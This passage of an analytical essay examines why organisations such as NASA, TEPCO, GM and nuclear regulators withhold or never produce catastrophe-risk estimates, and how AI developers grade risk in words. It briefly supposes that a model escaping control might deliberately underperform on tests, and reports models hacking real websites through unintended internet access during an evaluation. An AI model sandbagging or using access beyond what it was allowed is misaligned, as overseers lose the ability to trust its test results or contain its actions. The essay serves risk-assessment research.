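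An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that criminal groups break into hospital networks, lock the files and demand a ransom:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group, per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of locking the files before anyone notices | 0.25 | 0.25 |
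| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The model adds $40 million a year to the expected damage by making attempts more frequent and doubling the chance of taking control of the network. A developer would therefore know which abilities to restrict.

The $60 million is only a central estimate. Suppose the experts think that each of the six quantities could plausibly be half or twice the value in the table. If all six were twice as high, the damage would be 2^6 = 64 times as great, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, the damage will usually be within a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5, of the central estimate, or roughly $11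 million to $330 million a year.

Even this wide range could settle some decisions. If a safeguard would prevent most of the added damage for $1 million a year, it is probably worth buying even at the low end of the range. But if the experts all overestimate the model for the same reason, much as the chemical plant's identical generators could all fail for the same reason, their errors are not independent and the true range is wider.

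Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models in place of human experts, after checking the models' answers against people's. This is reasonable for questions where such a check is possible. Where it isn't, Kauk's results suggest more caution, because the models agree so closely that the total would look far more certain than it is.

The method suits misuse with known steps, and Murray and colleagues have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks. Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers can start from existing records and later check predictions against actual losses to see whether they were badly wrong. The risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate, although the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk without AI.

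Murray and colleagues want the method to cover loss of control too, but several parts of it then become difficult to apply. There is no baseline risk to start from, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. It is unclear what would count as an attacker or an attempt. Test scores may also be misleading, since a model trying to escape control might deliberately do badly. And the experts would have to estimate the probability of steps that nobody has seen a model complete.

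Even here, developers have some data. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. That is about one incident per 47,000 times a model had access. This rate is a poor guide to the overall danger, because these were tests of hacking and none of the incidents was close to a catastrophe. But it is a frequency for one step that could lead to a catastrophe, much like the engine failures that Feynman counted on NASA's test stands. Someone could also publish the result as a broad band. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to grade likelihood in bands that span orders of magnitude, which would be less precise than a percentage but much clearer than "low".

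### Documented and inferred motives

There is no evidence that any of these companies has calculated an overall probability of catastrophe and hidden it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review of the research section. It could also have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. These powers would make it easier to withhold a number, but they are not evidence that one exists. On present evidence, the companies are either declining to estimate the probability or describing it in words instead of numbers.

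The technical objection is the best-documented reason, because Cohere and Google DeepMind gave versions of it in their own frameworks. It is a good reason not to publish a single figure for loss of control, but a much weaker reason not to state a risk tolerance or publish a range for cyberattacks.

Competition clearly affects what the companies promise, since OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their rivals' behaviour into their frameworks. It may also keep them from publishing a probability. This is only an inference, but a plausible one, because the first company to publish a figure of 1 in 100 would look more dangerous than its silent rivals, even if it were the most careful of them.

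Fear of liability is another plausible motive, but nobody has produced a memo in which a company's lawyers advise against an estimate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal claims, and a company might also fear how a jury would react to a written estimate. A $1 million fine is unlikely to worry a company that spends billions on computers, but a lawsuit after a disaster could. The public statements of Amodei and Hubinger are some evidence against this motive, since a plaintiff's lawyer could quote those too.

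Companies may describe the risk in words rather than numbers because regulators accept words. The EU's rule on estimates supports this simpler, institutional explanation. The European Commission could test it by requiring a numerical range and seeing whether companies produced one without new data.

Anthropic also has investors to consider. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. Publishing a high probability of catastrophe might put off buyers or invite shareholder lawsuits, but any link between the share sale and the missing number is only inference. Anthropic was already grading its risks in words in October 2025, and it raised the misalignment grade in August 2026, which a company concerned only with reassuring investors would be unlikely to do.

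## How far the experiments explain the cases

The seven cases involve different kinds of refusal, so one explanation is unlikely to fit them all. NASA and the research funders each have two rows in the table because each refused in two different ways.

| Case | What happened | Did a number exist inside? | Reason given | Best-documented reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, shuttle | Managers used a far lower figure than many engineers did | Yes, about 1 in 100 | Testing could not verify a probability | Political pressure to make the shuttle look routine |
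| NASA, Artemis II | Officials would not state a loss-of-crew probability | Unclear | Little data, misleading models | The same, though concern about the public's reaction fits some facts better |
| TEPCO | Withheld tsunami estimates from the public | Yes | Methods still under development | Fear of a shutdown, which TEPCO later admitted |
| Car makers | GM apparently never estimated deaths from its ignition switch | No sign of one | None | GM classed the fault as a matter of "convenience" |
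| Physics laboratories | CERN reportedly told officials to call the risk "zero" | Upper bounds only | Accepted theory rules out a disaster | The same, plus fear of being misread |
| DHS, Kansas | Called the risk "extremely low", then cut its estimate about 1,000-fold | Its figures implied nearly 70% over 50 years | Outside sources of the disease were riskier | Careless analysis and optimism about staff |
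| NIH | Its contractor avoided an absolute probability | No sign of one | Poor accident records | The same |
| Intelligence agencies | Used words instead of numbers | Sometimes | Numbers suggest false precision | Official rules and professional habit |
| AI developers | Graded risks with words such as "low" | No evidence of one | Immature science | The same |

People who avoided a fact in the experiments never learned it. But some people at NASA and TEPCO did know the number, so neither organisation as a whole was avoiding it, even if particular managers would rather not have heard it. GM comes closest to the laboratory behaviour, since nobody there seems to have worked out how many people the switch might kill, but it is also the case with the least evidence about motive.

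### Looking at a number and producing one

In the hidden-payoff experiment, the payoffs already existed, and participants only had to click a button to see them. For a rare catastrophe, somebody usually has to produce the estimate, which takes skill and money. The first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear reactors, in the 1970s, took three years and cost $3 million, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the project. An organisation may decline to spend that much even if it doesn't dread the answer, so this difference weakens the analogy. The difference matters most for AI developers, who would have to estimate the chance of events that nobody has seen, and for the NIH's contractor, which had poor accident records to work from.

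Managers are more like the participants, because they only have to read what their staff produce. TEPCO's managers did read it, and then asked an engineering society to study the question. Participants could choose whether to look at the hidden payoffs, but if they disliked what they saw, they could not ask for a second opinion and keep the extra dollar while they waited. Asking for more information can serve as an excuse, as ignorance can, but the hidden-payoff experiments did not test this.

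### One person estimates and another decides

In the experiments, the participant who avoids the information also makes the decision. In an organisation, engineers usually estimate the risk and managers decide what to do about it. This can make ignorance easier, because a manager who never asks doesn't have to refuse anything. Managers can often choose whom to ask, too. In the laboratory market for advice, people who preferred not to know sought out advisers who would keep quiet. The shuttle's history offers a rough parallel, since the committee that oversaw the Wiggins study chose the failure rate the contractor would use. The committee wanted a lower number rather than silence, but the analogy still holds fairly well.

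But dividing the work can also produce ignorance that nobody wanted. At TEPCO, apparently nobody combined the tsunami estimates with the reactor engineers' knowledge of what a flood would do. In a laboratory version, one participant would know the chooser's payoffs, another would know the recipient's, and they would sit in separate rooms with no instruction to talk. Neither would have all the information, even though neither was avoiding it. The missing estimate at TEPCO therefore doesn't require a psychological explanation, and the avoidance rate in the experiments can't indicate how common such gaps are.

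### An estimate leaves a record

Participants could mostly stay ignorant in private, but a court, a legislature or a journalist may later obtain an organisation's written estimate. Organisations therefore have more reason to avoid estimates than participants had to avoid clicking to find out. Their motive also differs, because the participant wants to keep a good opinion of herself, whereas the company's lawyer wants to keep a memo out of a trial. GM's list of forbidden words fits the lawyer's motive, since telling engineers not to write "defect" did nothing to stop them from knowing about one.

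Officials also have some reason to expect one-sided treatment from people who read their figures. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports on research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who gave elected officials data on the performance of public services. The data made the politicians more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when performance was poor. If that is typical, bureaucrats are blamed for bad figures and get little credit for good ones, so they would do better to publish neither. However, the finding concerns ordinary performance data, and most officials will never be blamed for a rare catastrophe before they retire.

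Refusing to give a number can also leave a record. Reporters noted NASA's refusal to give odds for Artemis II, and some of the coverage was as alarming as a number might have been. In the Norwegian experiment, nearly everyone looked at the information when a third person might reveal it anyway. Similarly, an organisation that expects critics to publish an estimate has less to gain from withholding its own. Fouchier's late estimate for the influenza experiments fits this, although the halt in funding gave him another reason to provide one.

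### An estimate may be badly wrong

In the experiments, the payoffs shown by clicking the button were always correct. Estimates of rare catastrophes may be wrong by orders of magnitude, and repeated sampling can't show by how much. The chemical plant example shows how such errors change the value of information. Without a test, the owner had a 10% chance of losing $200,000 to a faulty generator, an expected cost of $20,000. A new generator cost $30,000.

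Suppose the free test is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the generator is faulty. It will report a fault with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and she will then buy a new generator. It will miss a real fault with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Her expected cost is:

26% × $30,000 + 2% × $200,000 = $11,800

The test is therefore worth $8,200 to her, about half as much as a perfect one. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a reported fault is real in 14% of cases. Keeping the generator after such a report would cost her about $28,600 on average, which is less than the cost of a new one, so the test can't change her decision.

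| How often the test is right | Value if she knows this | Value if she trusts the test completely |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| 80% | $8,200 | $8,200 |
| 60% | Nothing | −$600 |

The last column shows when the fear of false precision is reasonable. Free information can hurt people who trust it too much, though not people who know how reliable it is. Honeycutt seems to have had this in mind when he said that NASA's models could fool people. The hidden-payoff experiments didn't include information that people could trust too much, so they are a poor guide to the cases of the collider physicists and the NIH, whose experts disagreed by a factor of about two billion.

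A rough estimate is useless only if no plausible result would change the decision, or if the people using it will ignore its margin of error. TEPCO could have bought watertight doors for a small fraction of the price of a seawall, so even a very rough estimate of the tsunami risk could have been useful.

### What managers do with probabilities

Managers may also see a probability and make little use of it. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), which drew on studies of executives, March and Shapira concluded that managers were "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely different outcomes were. Managers paid particular attention to critical performance targets and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira later reported a survey of 700 managers whose personal expertise and perceptions strongly affected their decisions.

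This fits TEPCO quite well. Its risk management committee discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the plant's licence, which is a kind of target, and its managers left the defences unchanged after their engineers told them how likely a large wave was. It may also help to explain why Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, was glad to discard the probabilities. Someone who believes that careful design controls the danger might resent being given odds, as though he were gambling.

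But a manager who ignores probabilities has no reason to stop other people from publishing them. If Haggai Cohen's recollection is right, the head of NASA thought the Apollo estimate could do irreparable harm, so he was not indifferent to it. March and Shapira's findings therefore better explain why managers fail to ask for an estimate than why they suppress one. They also studied managerial decisions in general, and a manager who disregards a small chance of losing a contract might still take seriously a small chance of killing a crew.

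Professionals can give numbers when they have little to lose. In the experiments on numerical precision, national security officials gave percentages when researchers asked for them. At work, their organisation is more likely to be the obstacle than any inability to estimate.

### Distrust and blame

The historian Theodore Porter argues that organisations turn to numbers when outsiders do not trust their judgement. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) gives the example of American accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that standard figures often misled investors, who would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. Regulators wanted standard figures anyway, and the accountants were too weak to resist.

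The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, had a similar experience. A 1936 law let it build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity and railway companies, which resented the competition, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack its calculations. In California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River. They measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another fight like it. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers were doing cost–benefit analysis before economists joined them, so academic theory did not start it.

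On this theory, an organisation that outsiders trust can go on using its judgement. *In Numbers We Trust*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Porter's work, contrasts Britain's closed, informal style of regulation with America's open, quantitative and adversarial one.

The political scientist Christopher Hood starts instead from blame, arguing in *The Blame Game* that efforts to avoid it pervade government at every level. Boerbaitz's review of the book, also titled *The Blame Game*, describes three strategies: officials can manage how a failure looks, give the responsibility to somebody else, or adopt procedures that leave them less exposed. GM was managing appearances when it told staff to write "issue" instead of "problem". TEPCO gave the disputed earthquake forecast to an engineering society, and an intelligence analyst who picks a phrase from an official list is following a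 procedure.

All of these actions have innocent explanations too. Boerbaitz objects that it is very hard to tell officials who reorganise their work to avoid blame from officials who do it to improve the results. Hood answers that they may be doing both, which is sensible but makes his theory difficult to refute. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, tried to test it on six British systems of risk regulation. Only three faced substantial pressure to be more open, which is a small number from which to draw a general rule. The organisations in those three responded in various ways, and the overall pattern was partly consistent with a wish to prevent blame.

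The two theories differ most in what they predict for an organisation under attack. Porter would expect it to produce numbers by a fixed method. Hood would expect it to produce numbers if they reduce its exposure to blame, and to avoid producing them if they don't.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators are a good test, because within about 25 years they shelved accident estimates, commissioned a large study, partly disowned it and then adopted its methods. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 a study for the AEC found that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

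According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Congress requested an update in 1964. Reactors had become larger, so the consequences of an accident looked even worse. To put them in context, the AEC obtained two estimates of the probability of a major accident. One used the limited operating data and put it at no more than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other combined judgement with failure data and put the yearly chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff thought the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

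The AEC had an obvious motive for withholding the alarming probability. But it also shelved an extremely favourable one, as it would have done if its technical objection was sincere. This is not conclusive, because publishing the favourable probability would almost certainly have led people to ask about the consequences. The AEC was less scrupulous a few years later, when it left the worst accidents out of its environmental reports because it judged their chance to be 1 in 100 million, the top of the range its own staff had dismissed.

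By then the AEC was losing the trust of almost everyone who had power over it. In 1971 a federal court ordered it to consider a broader range of hazards. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted proof that the worst accidents could be ignored. A senator had asked for the unpublished update, and a lawyer for antinuclear groups later threatened to sue for it. Congress and the White House were considering proposals to break up the AEC. The AEC had promised the senator a new study that would include probabilities, but it gave the work to a few people with a budget of about $200,000. They made no progress because they also had dozens of licence applications to process. In March 1972 the AEC turned to an outsider, Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

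All this supports Porter's theory. The AEC's engineers relied on judgement and layers of protection for as long as outsiders let them, and attempted a full calculation once rivals and courts stopped accepting their word. The theory is less helpful in explaining why some people inside the industry had wanted probabilities earlier. General Electric, which built reactors, argued for using them in the 1960s because it hoped to make emergency cooling more reliable in exchange for looser rules on containment buildings. It later claimed that the chance of one type of accident was less than 1 in 400 trillion, which an AEC adviser called "nonsense".

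Hood's theory better explains how the AEC's leaders behaved once the study was under discussion. James Ramey, perhaps the most influential commissioner, did not want Rasmussen to study the consequences of an accident until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen presented a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious effects on health. Wellock calls that estimate more judgement than method. Distrust explains why the AEC needed a number, but its leaders also wanted some assurance about what the number would be.

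The 1974 draft was not quite what they expected. It put the overall chance of an accident at 1 in 17,000, about 60 times the traditional one in a million. It found that small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause contributed more to the risk than the dramatic accidents that engineers had designed against. The AEC still published the draft, which is some evidence against a simple theory of blame avoidance. The executive summary was more reassuring. It compared nuclear accidents with familiar dangers such as plane crashes, which was Ramey's idea. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, released the final study in 1975 and announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

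### Disowned in January, needed in March

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because data were missing and partly because the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe.

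On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. But in the same statement it supported wider use of PRA. It told its staff that they could use the method to compare accidents or designs, but should not estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data. Gryphon later made much the same distinction when assessing altered viruses. In reply to a letter written five days after the statement, the NRC said it had not withdrawn support for the study. Its staff were discouraged all the same, and Tom Murley, later one of its senior officials, recalled "a chilling effect".

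Distrust had helped to produce the number and now helped to discredit it. Porter's theory can accommodate this, because he argues that people accept a calculation only as long as they believe that rules dictated the answer, so any sign of creative judgement is damaging. Rasmussen's team had relied on judgement where data were missing, and the Lewis group found that the team had ignored or evaded some valid criticism. The simplest explanation for the NRC's statement is that the NRC thought the reviewers were right. A blame theorist might say that the NRC was distancing itself from a study that the AEC had started, but the NRC's chairman had praised the study in 1975, so disowning part of it was embarrassing.

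Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of human errors. The study had identified such accidents as major contributors to the risk. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) records that a presidential commission then called for more work on accident probabilities, and that the NRC's own inquiry criticised the agency for being slow to use the methods. By 1990 the NRC had published new assessments of five plants, estimating the chance of a core melt at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year at each. In 1995 it adopted a formal policy of using PRA more widely.

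The accident can hardly have made people trust the NRC more, so Porter's theory correctly predicts the return to numbers. So does the simpler idea that regulators adopted a method that had just proved useful. The two explanations differ on which numbers the agency should have emphasised. An agency that mainly wanted to satisfy sceptical outsiders would have promoted the total risk, as the 1975 summary did. Yet in 1983 the NRC was still warning against drawing final conclusions about safety from such totals, and it used PRA extensively to find weak points in particular plants. In a reference document published the following year, it admitted that nobody could check the totals directly, and that those for earthquakes, fires and floods might be wrong by a factor of 10 to 30. Usefulness therefore seems to have driven the revival at least as much as distrust did.

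Outside the nuclear industry, Porter's theory fits the cases where outsiders could demand an answer. Congress demanded one for the Kansas laboratory, and a presidential directive required one for Galileo. TEPCO and the AI companies have also faced much distrust, but nobody required TEPCO to publish its tsunami figures, and the European Union lets AI developers describe risk in words instead of numbers. At TEPCO, distrust seems to have had the opposite effect to the one Porter describes, because the company feared how residents and courts would respond to an admission of risk. Distrust probably leads organisations to publish numbers only when the people who distrust them have the power to demand those numbers.

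### Which explanation fits which refusal

Incentives best explain why organisations withhold estimates. A withheld estimate already exists, so the cost and difficulty of producing it can't be the reason. Information avoidance can't be the reason either, at least for the people who withheld the number, because they knew it. TEPCO's admissions are the best evidence for the role of incentives. An organisation may also sincerely believe that an unreliable figure would mislead. This explanation is most convincing when the organisation withholds flattering figures too, as the AEC did in the 1960s.

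When an estimate falls, it is easier to show that someone wanted a lower figure than to show that anyone cheated. NASA and DHS both had a motive to lower their estimates, but people who want a low figure may come to believe in it. One would have to know what the analysts privately thought to distinguish dishonesty from optimism. The avoidance experiments are of little help here because participants could not change the payoffs they were avoiding.

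Institutional explanations fit verbal substitution best. Intelligence agencies have official lists of phrases for likelihood, and AI companies work under rules that accept a qualitative estimate. The wish to avoid blame probably helps keep such rules in place, since Sherman Kent admitted that he and his colleagues had looked for wording that absolved them of responsibility. Information avoidance again fits the analysts poorly, because a writer who chooses "unlikely" already has some idea of the odds.

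The hardest cases to explain are those in which an organisation never produces an estimate. The technical objection is strong for the colliders, the absolute risk of a laboratory pandemic and the chance of losing control of an AI system, though the AI companies could more easily estimate narrower risks. For those narrower risks, and for Artemis II, the public record does not show whether officials would have given a number with better data or with less to lose.

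GM is the most plausible example of wilful ignorance. Other people bore most of the danger, a recall would have been expensive, and managers who didn't know the death toll could carry on as before. But the missing estimate would be just as well explained if managers sincerely believed the switch only affected convenience. Researchers could separate motives like these in the laboratory by changing who gained from ignorance, and even then they found that much of the ignorance came from inattention. Nobody can rerun GM's decisions under different conditions, and if no one at the company ever asked how many people the switch would kill, there is no memo explaining why they didn't ask.
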